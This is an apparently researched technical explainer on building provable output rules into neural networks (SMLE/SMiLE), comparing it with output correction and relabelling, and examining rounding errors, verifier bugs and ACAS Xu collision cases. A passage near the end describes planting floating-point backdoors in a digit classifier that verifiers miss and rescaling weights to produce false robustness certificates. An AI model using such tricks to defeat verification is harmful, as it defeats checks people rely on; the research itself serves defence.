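When the input condition is linear and the output condition consists of inequalities $c_k\cdot y\le d_k$, the required shift grows in proportion to the violation. The search becomes

$$\max_{x,\,z}\;\sum_k\max(0,\;c_k\cdot y-d_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x),\;\; z\in B(x),\;\; y=Wz+b .$$

The inner maximum prevents slack in one inequality from offsetting a violation of another. A solver represents it with a binary variable for each inequality. It needs another binary variable for each neuron to handle cases where the lower limit exceeds the upper one and clipping returns the lower limit. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Such programs are NP-hard in general, but this one is small because it excludes the backbone.

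The formula leaves out a scaling factor, so its value depends on how the designer writes the rule. The condition $10y\le10$ counts ten times as much as $y\le1$, although the two are equivalent. This can change which counterexample the search finds first, but it doesn't affect the proof, since the maximum is zero only if no counterexample exists.

The correction in step 4 is a convex quadratic program, as output correction is for several linear conditions.

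### Mutually exclusive classes

The second kind of rule forbids certain pairs of labels, as in the earlier example of drugs that clash. At least one of the two scores in a forbidden pair must be below zero. The easiest way to ensure this is to push down the lower score, so the search looks for an input and a box point that make the lower score of a forbidden pair as high as possible.

Correcting the weights is harder than it is for linear rules, because the solver has to choose which labels to give up at each point on the list. This makes the correction a mixed-integer quadratic program. The solver makes these choices during training, whereas output correction has to make them for each new input.

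SMLE and output correction can also produce different outputs. In the earlier example, drugs A, B and C scored 2, 3 and 2, and output correction dropped B, which clashed with the other two. SMLE minimises the change in the weights. Lowering one drug's score by $s$ at the point $z$ requires a squared change of at least $s^2/(\lVert z\rVert^2+1)$. In units of $1/(\lVert z\rVert^2+1)$, removing B therefore requires a squared change of at least 9, while removing A and C requires at least $4+4=8$, so SMLE keeps B. Changing the weights also changes the scores for other patients, including some who had no clash.

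### Whether training reaches zero violations

Nobody has proved that the algorithm always ends with a compliant network. Francobaldi and Lombardi write that they have not analysed its convergence in detail, and Francobaldi says in the thesis that there is no theoretical guarantee of reaching zero violations.

In the experiments, however, every network did. Francobaldi and Lombardi trained one network for each combination of task and rule, 144 in all:

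| Task | Rule | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute powers of the sum of 2 to 8 inputs | Random linear conditions on inputs and outputs | 54 |
| Forecast the next 4 values of a time series from the last 8 | Consecutive forecasts differ by no more than a set limit | 75 |
| Assign several labels to one example | Label pairs that are rare in the data never occur together | 15 |

A list that could hold one counterexample was enough for the linear rules, and a list that could hold ten was enough for the exclusive labels. The tasks are small, with at most 103 inputs and 14 outputs.

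Compliant weights always exist if at least one output satisfies the rule, because with $W$ set to zero the network can return that output for every input. The loop can still fail to reach compliant weights if its list holds too few counterexamples. Suppose the worked example has a second condition, that $y$ must be at least 0.05. After the first correction, $y=0.48z+0.04$ is too low at $z=0$. If the list can hold only one counterexample, the solver raises $b$ to 0.05, which lifts the output at $z=2$ to 1.01. Correcting that lowers $b$ to 0.048, which is too low again. The violations shrink fivefold with each round but never disappear. If the list can hold two counterexamples, the solver satisfies both conditions in one step, with $w=0.475$ and $b=0.05$. A small safety margin in each correction would also end the cycle.

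For linear rules with linear or constant bounding models, an unlimited list would in principle guarantee that the final loop ends. This is because the search can always return a corner of one of finitely many regions, the loop doesn't change these regions, and a corner on the list can't become a counterexample again. However, there may be far too many corners for this to help in practice, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting network's accuracy.

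### How closely the box fits

Training on the prediction loss alone makes the boxes grow, because clipping usually worsens the predictions of an accurate backbone and moving the limits apart reduces clipping. In the thesis, Francobaldi tried three penalties on box size and measured how often the check returned a false counterexample.

The test used one task with two inputs and ten linear rules, and the networks were trained without any enforcement. On average, about 15 percent of the counterexamples were false without a penalty, compared with under 2 percent with the best two of the three penalties. Prediction loss on held-out data followed a similar course with and without a penalty.

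Needless corrections could be rarer than the figures suggest, because a counterexample counts as false if the network's actual output complies at that input, even if the network violates the rule at another input. However, these networks had never learned the rules and so had many real violations. False counterexamples may make up a larger share near the end of enforcement, when few real violations remain.

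One of the two better penalties also has a weakness. It divides the squared size of the box by the squared size of the output weights, so halving every value in the last hidden layer and doubling the output weights cuts the penalty to a sixteenth without changing any outputs. The other penalty adds a term that penalizes the output weights instead of dividing by them, which discourages this rescaling. It also produced the smallest boxes.

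Francobaldi then compared the box check with exact searches on the complete SMLE network and on an ordinary network without limits. The box check always found the worst violation within the 300 seconds allowed, and its running time did not depend on the backbone. Both exact searches often ran out of time on the more complex networks. In most configurations, the exact search finished more often on the SMLE network than on the ordinary one, although the SMLE network has more parts. Simple limits narrow the range that an exact solver has to search.

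This test is weak evidence for the thesis's conclusion that exact verification is intractable even for medium-sized networks. The largest backbone tested had only 72 ReLU neurons, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, and specialised verifiers have handled ACAS Xu networks since 2017. The exact searches used a general-purpose solver on a laptop and had to find the worst violation, which is harder than deciding whether any violation exists. The comparison does confirm that the box check doesn't slow down as the backbone grows.

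The type of bounding model made little difference to accuracy. Francobaldi and Lombardi measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On the powers task, $R^2$ was 0.814 with constant limits and 0.819 with linear limits. On forecasting, it was 0.958 with constant limits and 0.953 with linear limits. The forecasting rule applies to every input, so constant limits lose little accuracy there.

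### Why the first algorithm failed on relational properties

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi extended the method in November 2025 to rules that compare two runs of the network, and changed its spelling to SMiLE. The rules have the form

$$\delta^-\le x_1-x_2\le\delta^+\;\Rightarrow\;\epsilon^-\le f(x_1)-f(x_2)\le\epsilon^+ ,$$

with a separate pair of limits for each input feature. This covers monotonicity, robustness and a form of fairness.

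The box check carries over directly, except that it now searches for two inputs and a point in each of their boxes. The training algorithm did not carry over, because it corrects only the output layer. In the earlier example, the network is $y=0.48z+0.04$ and the box runs from 0 to 2. The search can pick $z=2$ for one of two similar inputs and $z=0$ for the other, so their outputs differ by 0.96. If the outputs may differ by at most 0.1 and only the output layer can change, $w$ has to fall to 0.05, and the network then returns almost the same answer for every input.

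The better remedy is to narrow the boxes and let them move with the input. If each box is 0.1 wide and shifts by at most 0.1 between similar inputs, the largest difference is $0.48\times0.2=0.096$, and the output layer can stay as it is. The correction then has to adjust the bounding models too. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi found the exact version of that problem impractical to solve because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown limits.

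### The relational algorithm

They therefore replaced the exact correction with a penalty and dual ascent. The new algorithm has three phases.

The first training phase prepares the limits. Ordinary training can leave some boxes wide and others so narrow that the lower limit rises above the upper one. When the limits cross, clipping returns the lower limit whatever the backbone computes, so no gradient reaches the backbone through that neuron. To prevent this, the first phase adds two terms to the loss. One penalizes poor predictions when the lower or upper limits replace the backbone's values, and the other penalizes backbone values outside the limits.

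The main phase works as follows:

1. If there is no unresolved counterexample, search for a new one.
2. Take a gradient step on all the weights to reduce the prediction loss, any crossing of the limits, and the violation at the current counterexample.
3. Raise the penalty weight in proportion to the remaining violation, and return to step 1.

The worst points always lie at corners of their boxes because the output layer is linear. The algorithm records which corner each point of a counterexample occupies, so the point moves with the box when the limits change. If it stored fixed coordinates instead, a tiny change in the limits could leave the point just outside the box. The counterexample would then seem resolved, and the algorithm would have to start another slow search.

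The search also now stops as soon as it finds any counterexample, not necessarily the worst one, or proves that none exists. It starts with a time limit of two seconds. If it reaches the limit without either result, it doubles the limit and continues, for up to eight rounds.

The main phase rarely removes every violation. A last phase, which doesn't use the training data, alternates between searching for violations and correcting them. Each correction uses dual ascent to remove one violation while keeping the output layer and the bounding models close to their previous weights. If the search proves that no violations remain, the rule holds for all inputs. If the phase runs out of rounds first, the solver can still give an upper bound on the largest violation. For example, a network that should keep differences below 0.1 might be proven never to exceed 0.12.

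### A limit on what the backbone can add

Under these relational rules, the backbone matters less than the architecture suggests. The rules also apply when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same input, since a difference of zero is within the permitted range. The check then compares any two points in the same box, including the clipped value $\bar z$ and the corner $l(x)$. For a network that passes the check with a permitted difference of $\epsilon$, it follows that

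$$\big|\,f(x)-(W\,l(x)+b)\,\big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } x.$$

The network's output therefore never differs by more than $\epsilon$ from that of a small model made up of the lower limits and the output layer. A larger backbone can only refine the answer within that margin. Trace properties don't impose this limit, because the box can be wide as long as all its outputs satisfy the property.

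This is also why the method can't usefully enforce exact monotonicity. With $\epsilon=0$, the output layer would have to return the same value for every point in a box, so the backbone would have no influence. In the thesis, Francobaldi therefore requires only that $f(x_1)\le f(x_2)+\epsilon$ whenever $x_1\le x_2$. Because the rule covers every such pair, small decreases can't add up to more than $\epsilon$.

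### Monotonicity and fairness

The monotonicity test used nine functions of one input, each a rising line with a wave added. All nine fall in places, so no monotone network can fit them perfectly. The networks followed the rising parts of the functions and flattened out where the functions fell. Their $R^2$ ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and every network reached zero violations of the monotonicity rule, allowing for its tolerance.

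The fairness test used three data sets: Compas, on whether a defendant will reoffend; Law, on admission to law school; and Crime, on the rate of violent crime in a community. For any two inputs identical except for race, the network's outputs had to differ by at most $\epsilon$. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi compared SMiLE with CertiFair, a 2023 method that uses sound bounds to penalise unfairness but doesn't prove that the finished network complies. In their plots, the SMiLE networks were more accurate than CertiFair's at similar or lower unfairness. All 15 SMiLE networks had zero violations.

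Some of these guarantees still allow large differences. Each output on Compas and Law is a score $s$ that corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. With $\epsilon=1$, the loosest limit on Compas, two defendants who differ only in race could receive estimated risks of 38 and 62 percent. The loosest limit on Law, $\epsilon=5$, would allow admission probabilities of 8 and 92 percent. Even a small $\epsilon$ allows different decisions when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

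A simpler way to meet this rule is to leave race out of the network's inputs, which gives both people the same answer. The experiments don't include that comparison, so they show that SMiLE can enforce such a rule but not that SMiLE is necessary. The method would be more useful for fairness rules that also let other features vary slightly, because leaving out one input can't guarantee those.

### Robustness on handwritten digits

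In the last test, a network classified MNIST digits, with a positive score meaning "zero" and a negative score meaning "not zero". For any two images that differ by at most $\delta$ per pixel, the scores may differ by at most $\epsilon$. If a score is above $\epsilon$ or below $-\epsilon$, changing each pixel by at most $\delta$ cannot reverse the answer, so the network can certify it with a single comparison. Otherwise it issues a warning.

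The comparison method was CROWN-IBP, which trains for robustness only around the training images and computes new bounds for every image it certifies. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, accuracy under a gradient attack and certified accuracy, in percent. The results cover 1,000 test images, and the SMiLE results are averages over three values of $\epsilon$.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network | CROWN-IBP | SMiLE |
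|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6 / 99.5 / 0 | 100 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.8 / 98.47 / 97.57 |
| 0.05 | 99.6 / 90.4 / 0 | 99.7 / 99.4 / 99.2 | 97.87 / 96.07 / 94.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.6 / 66.8 / 0 | 99.6 / 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.87 / 92.17 / 90.57 |

SMiLE was much faster than CROWN-IBP. It predicted and certified the test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.20 seconds. The ordinary network took 0.02 seconds to predict them without certifying anything. Training took 7,717 seconds for SMiLE and 14,138 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

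At a change of 0.1, SMiLE's certified accuracy of 90.57 percent is about the same as that of a classifier that always answers "not zero". Such a classifier would be correct about 90 percent of the time, because roughly nine in ten MNIST digits are not zeros, and all its answers would be certified, because they never change. However, SMiLE's accuracy on unchanged images shows that it did learn to recognise many zeros.

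Part of the gap comes from SMiLE's stricter guarantee, which covers every possible image, including random noise, whereas CROWN-IBP needs good bounds only around real digits. The bounding models are another likely cause. They were linear in this test, so the small model that limits the backbone's influence was a linear classifier of the raw pixels. A certified score is more than $\epsilon$ from zero, and the linear classifier's score is within $\epsilon$ of the certified score, so the two always have the same sign. The deep network therefore can't certify a correct answer for any image that the linear classifier gets wrong. More flexible bounding models would relax this restriction but make the search for counterexamples harder.

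## What each route costs in accuracy and computing time

SMLE and output correction can guarantee the same trace property, so the choice between them depends on accuracy and computing time. Output correction takes extra time at every prediction, while SMLE takes most of its extra time during training. SMLE's limits on the last hidden layer may also reduce accuracy. Relabelling the training data takes less computing time than either method but gives no guarantee.

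### Four methods on the same tasks

Francobaldi and Lombardi compared these methods on the 144 combinations of task and rule that they used to test SMLE: nine synthetic regression tasks with six rules each, 25 time series with three rules each, and five multi-label data sets with three rules each. For every combination they obtained predictions in four ways:

- Relabelling: an ordinary network learns from labels projected onto the compliant set.
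- Output correction: an ordinary network learns from the original labels, and a solver projects its outputs at the moment of use.
- SMLE: an SMLE network learns from the projected labels.
- Oracle: a program projects the true test labels, without any network.

The projection is the same throughout. In regression it picks the nearest compliant point, and in classification it picks the most probable compliant set of labels. The oracle's score therefore shows how much accuracy is lost to the rule itself.

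| | Relabelling | Output correction | SMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs with violations, hardest synthetic rules | Almost 20% on average, over 50% in the worst cases | None | None |
| Average $R^2$, time series | Above 0.95 | Above 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| Prediction time, multi-label tasks (relabelling = 1) | 1 | Up to 8,192 ($2^{13}$) | About 2 |

On the synthetic tasks, all the methods became less accurate as the rules became harder. On the hardest rules, output correction matched the oracle and relabelling did better. SMLE was usually about as accurate as the other methods, and more accurate on some multi-label tasks. Francobaldi and Lombardi describe it as slightly less accurate than the alternatives, but Francobaldi concludes in the thesis that it matches them.

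### Why only a non-compliant network can beat the oracle

Relabelling's higher score on the hard rules is a sign of violations. The oracle returns the compliant point nearest to the true label $y$, so for every compliant prediction $p$,

$$\lVert p-y\rVert^2\;\ge\;\lVert\Pi_C(y)-y\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a dose must be at most 10 milligrams and the label is 12. The oracle returns 10, which has a squared error of 4, the smallest possible under this limit. A network that returns 11 has a squared error of 1 but breaks the limit. The same argument works for multi-label tasks, where the oracle changes as few labels as possible.

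The violation rates may make relabelling look better than it is because they are shares of all test inputs, including those the rule doesn't cover. The rate among covered inputs is at least as high. They may also make relabelling look worse than it is, because they count violations of any size. Projection puts the corrected labels exactly on the border of the allowed region. If many labels above 10 become 10, a network with small errors in both directions will exceed the limit about half the time, though only slightly. Projecting the labels onto a stricter limit, such as 9.8, would probably prevent many of these violations, but the comparison doesn't include that variant.

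Geometry also explains why output correction matched the oracle. Projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, so

$$\lVert\Pi_C(f(x))-\Pi_C(y)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-y\rVert .$$

The synthetic labels are noise-free values of a function, so a network that has learned the function well is close to $y$, and its corrected output is at least as close to the oracle's answer. No guaranteed method can do much better. For linear rules and squared error, SMLE can at best match a well-trained network with a corrector.

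The oracle is a less useful benchmark when labels are noisy. On the time series it almost always scored close to 1, because it starts from the true future values, which no forecaster knows. That score shows that the rules fit the data, but not how accurate a forecast that follows the rules could be.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

SMLE was combined with relabelling, so its results reflect both methods. Francobaldi reports that preliminary experiments found no benefit from relabelled data for output correction, but gives no figures. In the thesis, the SMLE networks for the synthetic tasks also had the selector that checks whether a rule applies to an input. Francobaldi describes no such addition for the relabelled networks, which would have to learn from labels that change abruptly at the border of the rule's region. This difficulty may account for some of their violations.

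Francobaldi and Lombardi selected time series that the networks trained on relabelled data predicted well, but on which they broke at least one rule. This selection raises the accuracy of all the methods and ensures that those networks have some violations. The rules limit the change between consecutive forecasts to the 90th, 95th or 100th percentile of the changes in the series. At the 100th percentile, every label already complies, so relabelling is the same as ordinary training.

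The multi-label data sets are small; the smallest describes 194 flags, which leaves about 39 for testing. Francobaldi and Lombardi also trained each method only once per task and rule, so small differences in accuracy between methods could easily be chance. The largest feedforward network in the main comparison had 288 ReLU neurons, slightly fewer than one ACAS Xu network. Francobaldi and Lombardi both designed SMLE and implemented the methods they compared it with, so an independent team might have found a faster corrector.

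### Where the 8,000-fold slowdown comes from

The slowdown occurs with rules that forbid certain pairs of labels. Finding the best correction under these rules is NP-hard in general. The strictest set of rules forbids about 60 percent of all pairs.

However, no data set in these problems has more than 14 labels, so there are at most $2^{14}=16{,}384$ possible label sets. A program could list the compliant sets once, store them, and add up the scores of each set for every new input. That takes at most about 230,000 additions, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond. Francobaldi and Lombardi used a general-purpose solver, and much of the slowdown probably comes from setting up and solving a new optimisation problem for each prediction. The stored list doubles with each extra label, so this method would not work for 40 labels.

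A corrector can also give up the search for the best answer, because the guarantee requires only a compliant one. When some pairs of labels are forbidden, a program can go through the labels from highest score to lowest and skip any that clash with a label already chosen. This is fast for any number of labels but sometimes less accurate. In the earlier example with three drugs, it would keep drug B instead of the better pair, A and C.

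The slowdown ratio also depends on how fast the uncorrected network is. In the thesis's test on handwritten digits, the uncorrected network took about 20 microseconds per image, so a slowdown of 8,192 times brings each prediction to about 0.16 seconds. That is far too slow for controlling a motor but acceptable for checking a prescription. If the network itself took a second, the same correction would add only about 16 percent to the computing time. SMLE's factor of two may shrink in the same way, since its limits add little work to a large backbone.

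Linear rules take much less computing time to enforce. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a projection layer for convex conditions. The layer splits the conditions into equations and simple ranges, and projects onto each set in turn. With 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the network and its projection took 5.6 milliseconds for one input on a graphics card. A batch of 1,024 inputs took 13 milliseconds, or about 0.013 milliseconds each. With ten times as many outputs and conditions, one input took 6.3 milliseconds and a batch took 280. The layer stops after a fixed number of steps, so the inequalities hold only to within a small tolerance.

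Non-linear conditions fall between these cases. In one test, *ENFORCE* (2025) reports the same accuracy as unconstrained networks, but predictions took about 100 times as long because the layer needed four to five rounds of correction on average.

### Counting the training time

SMLE predicts quickly, but training it takes a lot of computation. On the synthetic tasks, each pass over the data has 32 gradient steps, each followed by a search for a counterexample. Training can last up to 1,000 passes, so one network may need as many as 32,000 searches. Training usually stops earlier, once accuracy no longer improves.

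The thesis gives training times only for the digit test, which used the later relational algorithm. The ordinary network trained in 136 seconds, while SMiLE took 57 times as long and CROWN-IBP 104 times as long. Among other methods, HardNet took 17 times as long as a plain network on its 100-variable problem, and DeepSaDe took between 9 and 420 times as long as the networks it was compared with.

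If a guarantee adds $T$ seconds to training, and output correction would add $t$ seconds to each prediction, the two use equal amounts of computing time after

$$N=\frac{T}{t}$$

predictions. SMiLE's extra training time in the digit test was 7,581 seconds. Against a corrector that takes 0.16 seconds, that pays off after fewer than 50,000 predictions. Against the self-correcting layer of Leino and colleagues, which added 0.26 milliseconds on ACAS Xu, it takes about 29 million. These times come from different tasks, so they show only the scale of the trade-off. The formula also ignores the small delay that SMiLE itself adds to each prediction.

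### Evidence from other groups

No independent group has repeated the comparison with SMLE, but several have tested parts of the same question. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) compares three ways to use a constraint layer on 1,024 optimisation problems with 12 variables. The table gives the average gap to the best possible objective value for the paper's new layer and an earlier one, RAYEN.

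| Layer | Active throughout training | Added after training | Added, then trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-radial projection | 0.026 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| RAYEN | 0.031 | 0.176 | 0.036 |

Adding the layer after training made the gap six to nine times as large, but 30 more passes over the data removed almost all of the difference. A designer can therefore add the layer to an existing network and then train the network further to adapt to it. This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary projection, because RAYEN moves a non-compliant output towards a fixed point inside the permitted region and may move it much further than projection to the nearest compliant point would.

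Correcting the outputs after training doesn't work for some problems. Grontas and colleagues point out that a network trained without the constraint diverges if the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow and only the constraint limits their size. This can happen when the network learns from an objective instead of from labels.

*PlantPose* (2026) tests a combinatorial rule. The network reconstructs a plant's skeleton as points and connections, which must form a tree, with every point connected and no loops. The table gives the share of outputs that are trees and the F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall.

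| Where the rule applies | Synthetic plants: F1 / trees | Roots: F1 / trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.953 / 36.2% | 0.719 / 35.9% |
| Only at prediction | 0.965 / 100% | 0.799 / 100% |
| Only in training | 0.970 / 56.5% | 0.718 / 37.2% |
| Both | 0.977 / 100% | 0.833 / 100% |

On the roots, correction alone produced about 70 percent of the total gain, and training with the rule produced the rest. Correction improved accuracy here because real plant roots do form trees. The rule also shows that combinatorial rules can be quick to enforce, since a standard algorithm finds the best tree quickly even though the number of possible trees is enormous.

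Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues (2026), in *CG4AI*, argue for putting the extra work into training. Their method trains several models and averages their outputs with weights that add up to 1. For fixed models, a linear condition on the averaged output is also linear in these weights, so a linear program can choose them. The linear program also identifies the conditions that are hardest to satisfy, and the next model is trained with more emphasis on the inputs they apply to.

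Suppose one model returns a dose of 12 for a patient, another returns 7, and the limit is 10. If the first model has weight $\lambda$, the condition is $12\lambda+7(1-\lambda)\le10$, so $\lambda$ can be at most 0.6. If the limit falls to 9, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.4, and the designer only has to re-solve the linear program. Changing a rule this way takes much less computing time than with most training methods, as long as the existing models can satisfy the new rule. However, the linear program enforces the rule only for the inputs on its list, and a separate search has to find other inputs to add.

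HardNet uses a fixed formula for linear conditions that meet its assumptions, so Magnouche and colleagues go too far when they object that projection methods such as HardNet have to solve an optimisation problem for every input. They also overstate the speed of their own method when they say it adds no time to predictions, because an average of several models requires running every model whose weight isn't zero.

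### The cheapest route in each case

| Situation | Cheapest suitable route |
|---|---|
| The data agree with the rule, and rare violations are tolerable | Relabelling |
| Projection is easy (a range, a linear condition, an order of classes) | Output correction |
| Projection is hard, but there are few possible outputs | Output correction with a stored list |
| Projection is hard, the rule is stable and predictions are numerous | SMLE |
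| The rule changes often | Output correction |

How well the data agree with the rule also affects the cost of correction. A corrector needs to run its slow step only when the network's output breaks the rule. If checking takes $t_{\text{check}}$, projecting takes $t_{\text{project}}$ and a share $p$ of the outputs are non-compliant, the average extra time is

$$t_{\text{check}}+p\,t_{\text{project}} .$$

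If projection takes 0.16 seconds and 1 percent of outputs break the rule, it adds an average of 1.6 milliseconds per input. If half of the outputs break the rule, it adds 80 milliseconds. When the data conflict with the rule, it can therefore make sense to train on relabelled data, so that fewer outputs need correcting, and still keep a corrector. With such data, every guaranteed method will lose at least as much accuracy as the oracle.

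A system with a strict deadline must meet it every time, not just on average. An aircraft that must respond within 50 milliseconds can't wait 160 milliseconds even once in a thousand encounters. It needs either a corrector that is fast even in the worst case, such as a formula or the quick selection described above, or a network that complies without correction.

Output correction has the clearest advantage when the rules change often, because repeating SMiLE's training on the digit task would take more than two hours for each new rule.

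### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train several networks per task with each method, using the same architecture and tuning effort. It would include the combinations missing from the published results: SMLE on original labels, relabelling with a safety margin, and output correction with and without relabelled data, both before and after further training with the corrector active. It would use the fastest available corrector for each rule. The researchers would report training time, average and worst prediction time, and the number and size of violations.

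The tasks should include linear rules, where in theory SMLE can at best tie with output correction on squared error, and rules over 50 or more labels, which are too many for a stored list. If quick approximate correction were as accurate as SMLE on those larger rules, there would be little reason to build the guarantee in during training when a corrector can stay attached. If SMLE were clearly more accurate on them, the extra hours of training would be worthwhile for a stable rule.

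## What a proof about the network leaves uncovered

A guarantee is worth the effort only if it still holds when the network is in use. A proof about a network covers a mathematical function, evaluated once, on inputs that meet a written condition. In use, a computer rounds the network's numbers, each output can affect the next input, and the developer may later change the weights. How much of the guarantee still holds depends partly on whether it was obtained by training, data editing or output correction.

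### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact. Computers use floating point, which rounds numbers to about 7 significant digits in single precision (32 bits, a common format for running networks) and about 16 in double precision (64 bits). Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In single precision, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Subtracting first gives 1.

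Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's claims false. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network, and they constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

Rounding errors can make a robustness certificate false even when the certifier is cautious. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates for all three image networks tested, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the top class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead over every other class exceeds $L\varepsilon$, then in exact arithmetic no input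 change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can alter the answer. For the networks as originally trained, the false certificates occurred only at radii $\varepsilon$ of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found none at normal radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

Deliberately chosen weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision, adding such a large constant rounds away the last digits of the neurons' values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent,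 were false.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a digit classifier, using sums like $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ as switches. One version classified 98.11 percent of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11 percent in single precision. Another version's accuracy changed by the same amount when the PyTorch library processed digits on a graphics card one at a time instead of ten at a time. Each of the ten verifier set-ups tested missed a backdoor triggered by a precision other than its own. All ten caught the batch-size backdoor, but six missed a related one that became active in one of the eight environments tested.

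### What margins and sound rounding repair

Solvers also introduce errors, because they usually accept a solution that breaks a condition by a tiny amount, such as a millionth. Proving a slightly stricter rule than the one required leaves a margin for these errors. Francobaldi and Lombardi allow for solver tolerances in this way but leave floating-point errors to future work. Their method needs the margin because projection moves the output weights exactly to the edge of what the rule allows, where even a tiny rounding error can break it.

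The SMLE architecture makes this repair easier than it is for most networks. Clipping returns either the backbone's value or one of the limits, without rounding, so rounding errors in the backbone can't affect the proof. (The program must also reject values that aren't valid numbers.) Only errors in the limits and the output layer matter. For a sum of $n$ products, a classical bound on the rounding error is approximately

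$$n\,u\sum_i |w_i z_i|,$$

where $u$ is about $6\times10^{-8}$ in single precision. With 100 neurons and a sum of 20, the error is at most about 0.00012. A margin of 0.001 would cover it and leave some room for errors in the limits.

For ordinary networks, Murray adds a second term to the certifier's test, so the lead must exceed $L\varepsilon$ plus a bound on how far rounding can shift the outputs anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the networks with the added constants. In single precision, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.40 to 95.17 percent on MNIST, but from 35.95 to 16.96 percent on CIFAR-10. Measuring some of the rounding errors with a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52 percent. The new test did not reduce accuracy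 in double precision, but it certified nothing in half precision (16 bits).

Szász and colleagues argue that a sound verifier must know the precision and order of operations in the deployed program, because covering every possible order would take too much computation. This is too pessimistic if a conservative answer is acceptable, since the classical bound above holds for any order of additions. The bound grows with the size of the numbers, so a hidden weight of $2^{24}$ would make it very large and the network would fail the check, as it should.

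Another approach is to translate the network into C code and check it with a program verifier that models floating point exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares such tools on 912 tasks. In the basic set-up, ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 162 tasks, running out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled 371 correctly but reported violations in 121 others where the property held.

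Correctors and constraint layers largely avoid these problems because they act on the numbers the computer actually produced. Clipping a dose involves only comparisons, and the self-correcting layer of Leino and colleagues only reorders existing scores. Rounding can push a projected output just outside the limit, but the designer can project to a point slightly inside it and check the result again.

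### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can also contain bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results that can't all be right. On 200 queries about networks for CIFAR-100, the tool NNV was credited with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 queries had both a proof and a counterexample. A second count, which allowed an error of one millionth when checking counterexamples, marked 19 of NNV's results as incorrect.

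The conflict may have arisen because, for large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding may also have contributed, since Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another.

The proposed remedy is for verifiers to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain that this slows verification, because the proofs can become very large and some shortcuts have to be switched off. They propose proving the property for a smaller network, then proving that its range of outputs always includes those of the original. They had not yet tested how much this would help. A corrector is easier to check because it may be only a few lines of code.

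### The system around the network

The ACAS Xu properties constrain one piece of advice at a time, but a collision-avoidance system issues new advice every second, and each turn changes the encounter to which the next advice applies. In a head-on encounter, a network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right". It would satisfy the head-on rule at every step because it would never advise "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

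Even a steady turn comes too late in the encounters that this rule covers, because the aircraft meet within 0.93 seconds. At 1,000 feet per second, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second (0.052 radians) moves an aircraft sideways by only

$$\tfrac12\times1000\times0.052\times0.93^2\approx 23\ \text{feet}.$$

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other, so an aircraft can follow the rule perfectly and still have one.

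Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, so a program can run the network on each grid point. The method starts from every kind of collision and works backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. If it finds one, it replays the flight with the original network, without the rounding.

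The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system turned its aircraft back into the path of an intruder it was already moving away from. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

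Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. On average, a batch contained 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and converged. In all of these collisions, the system's own aircraft flew at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

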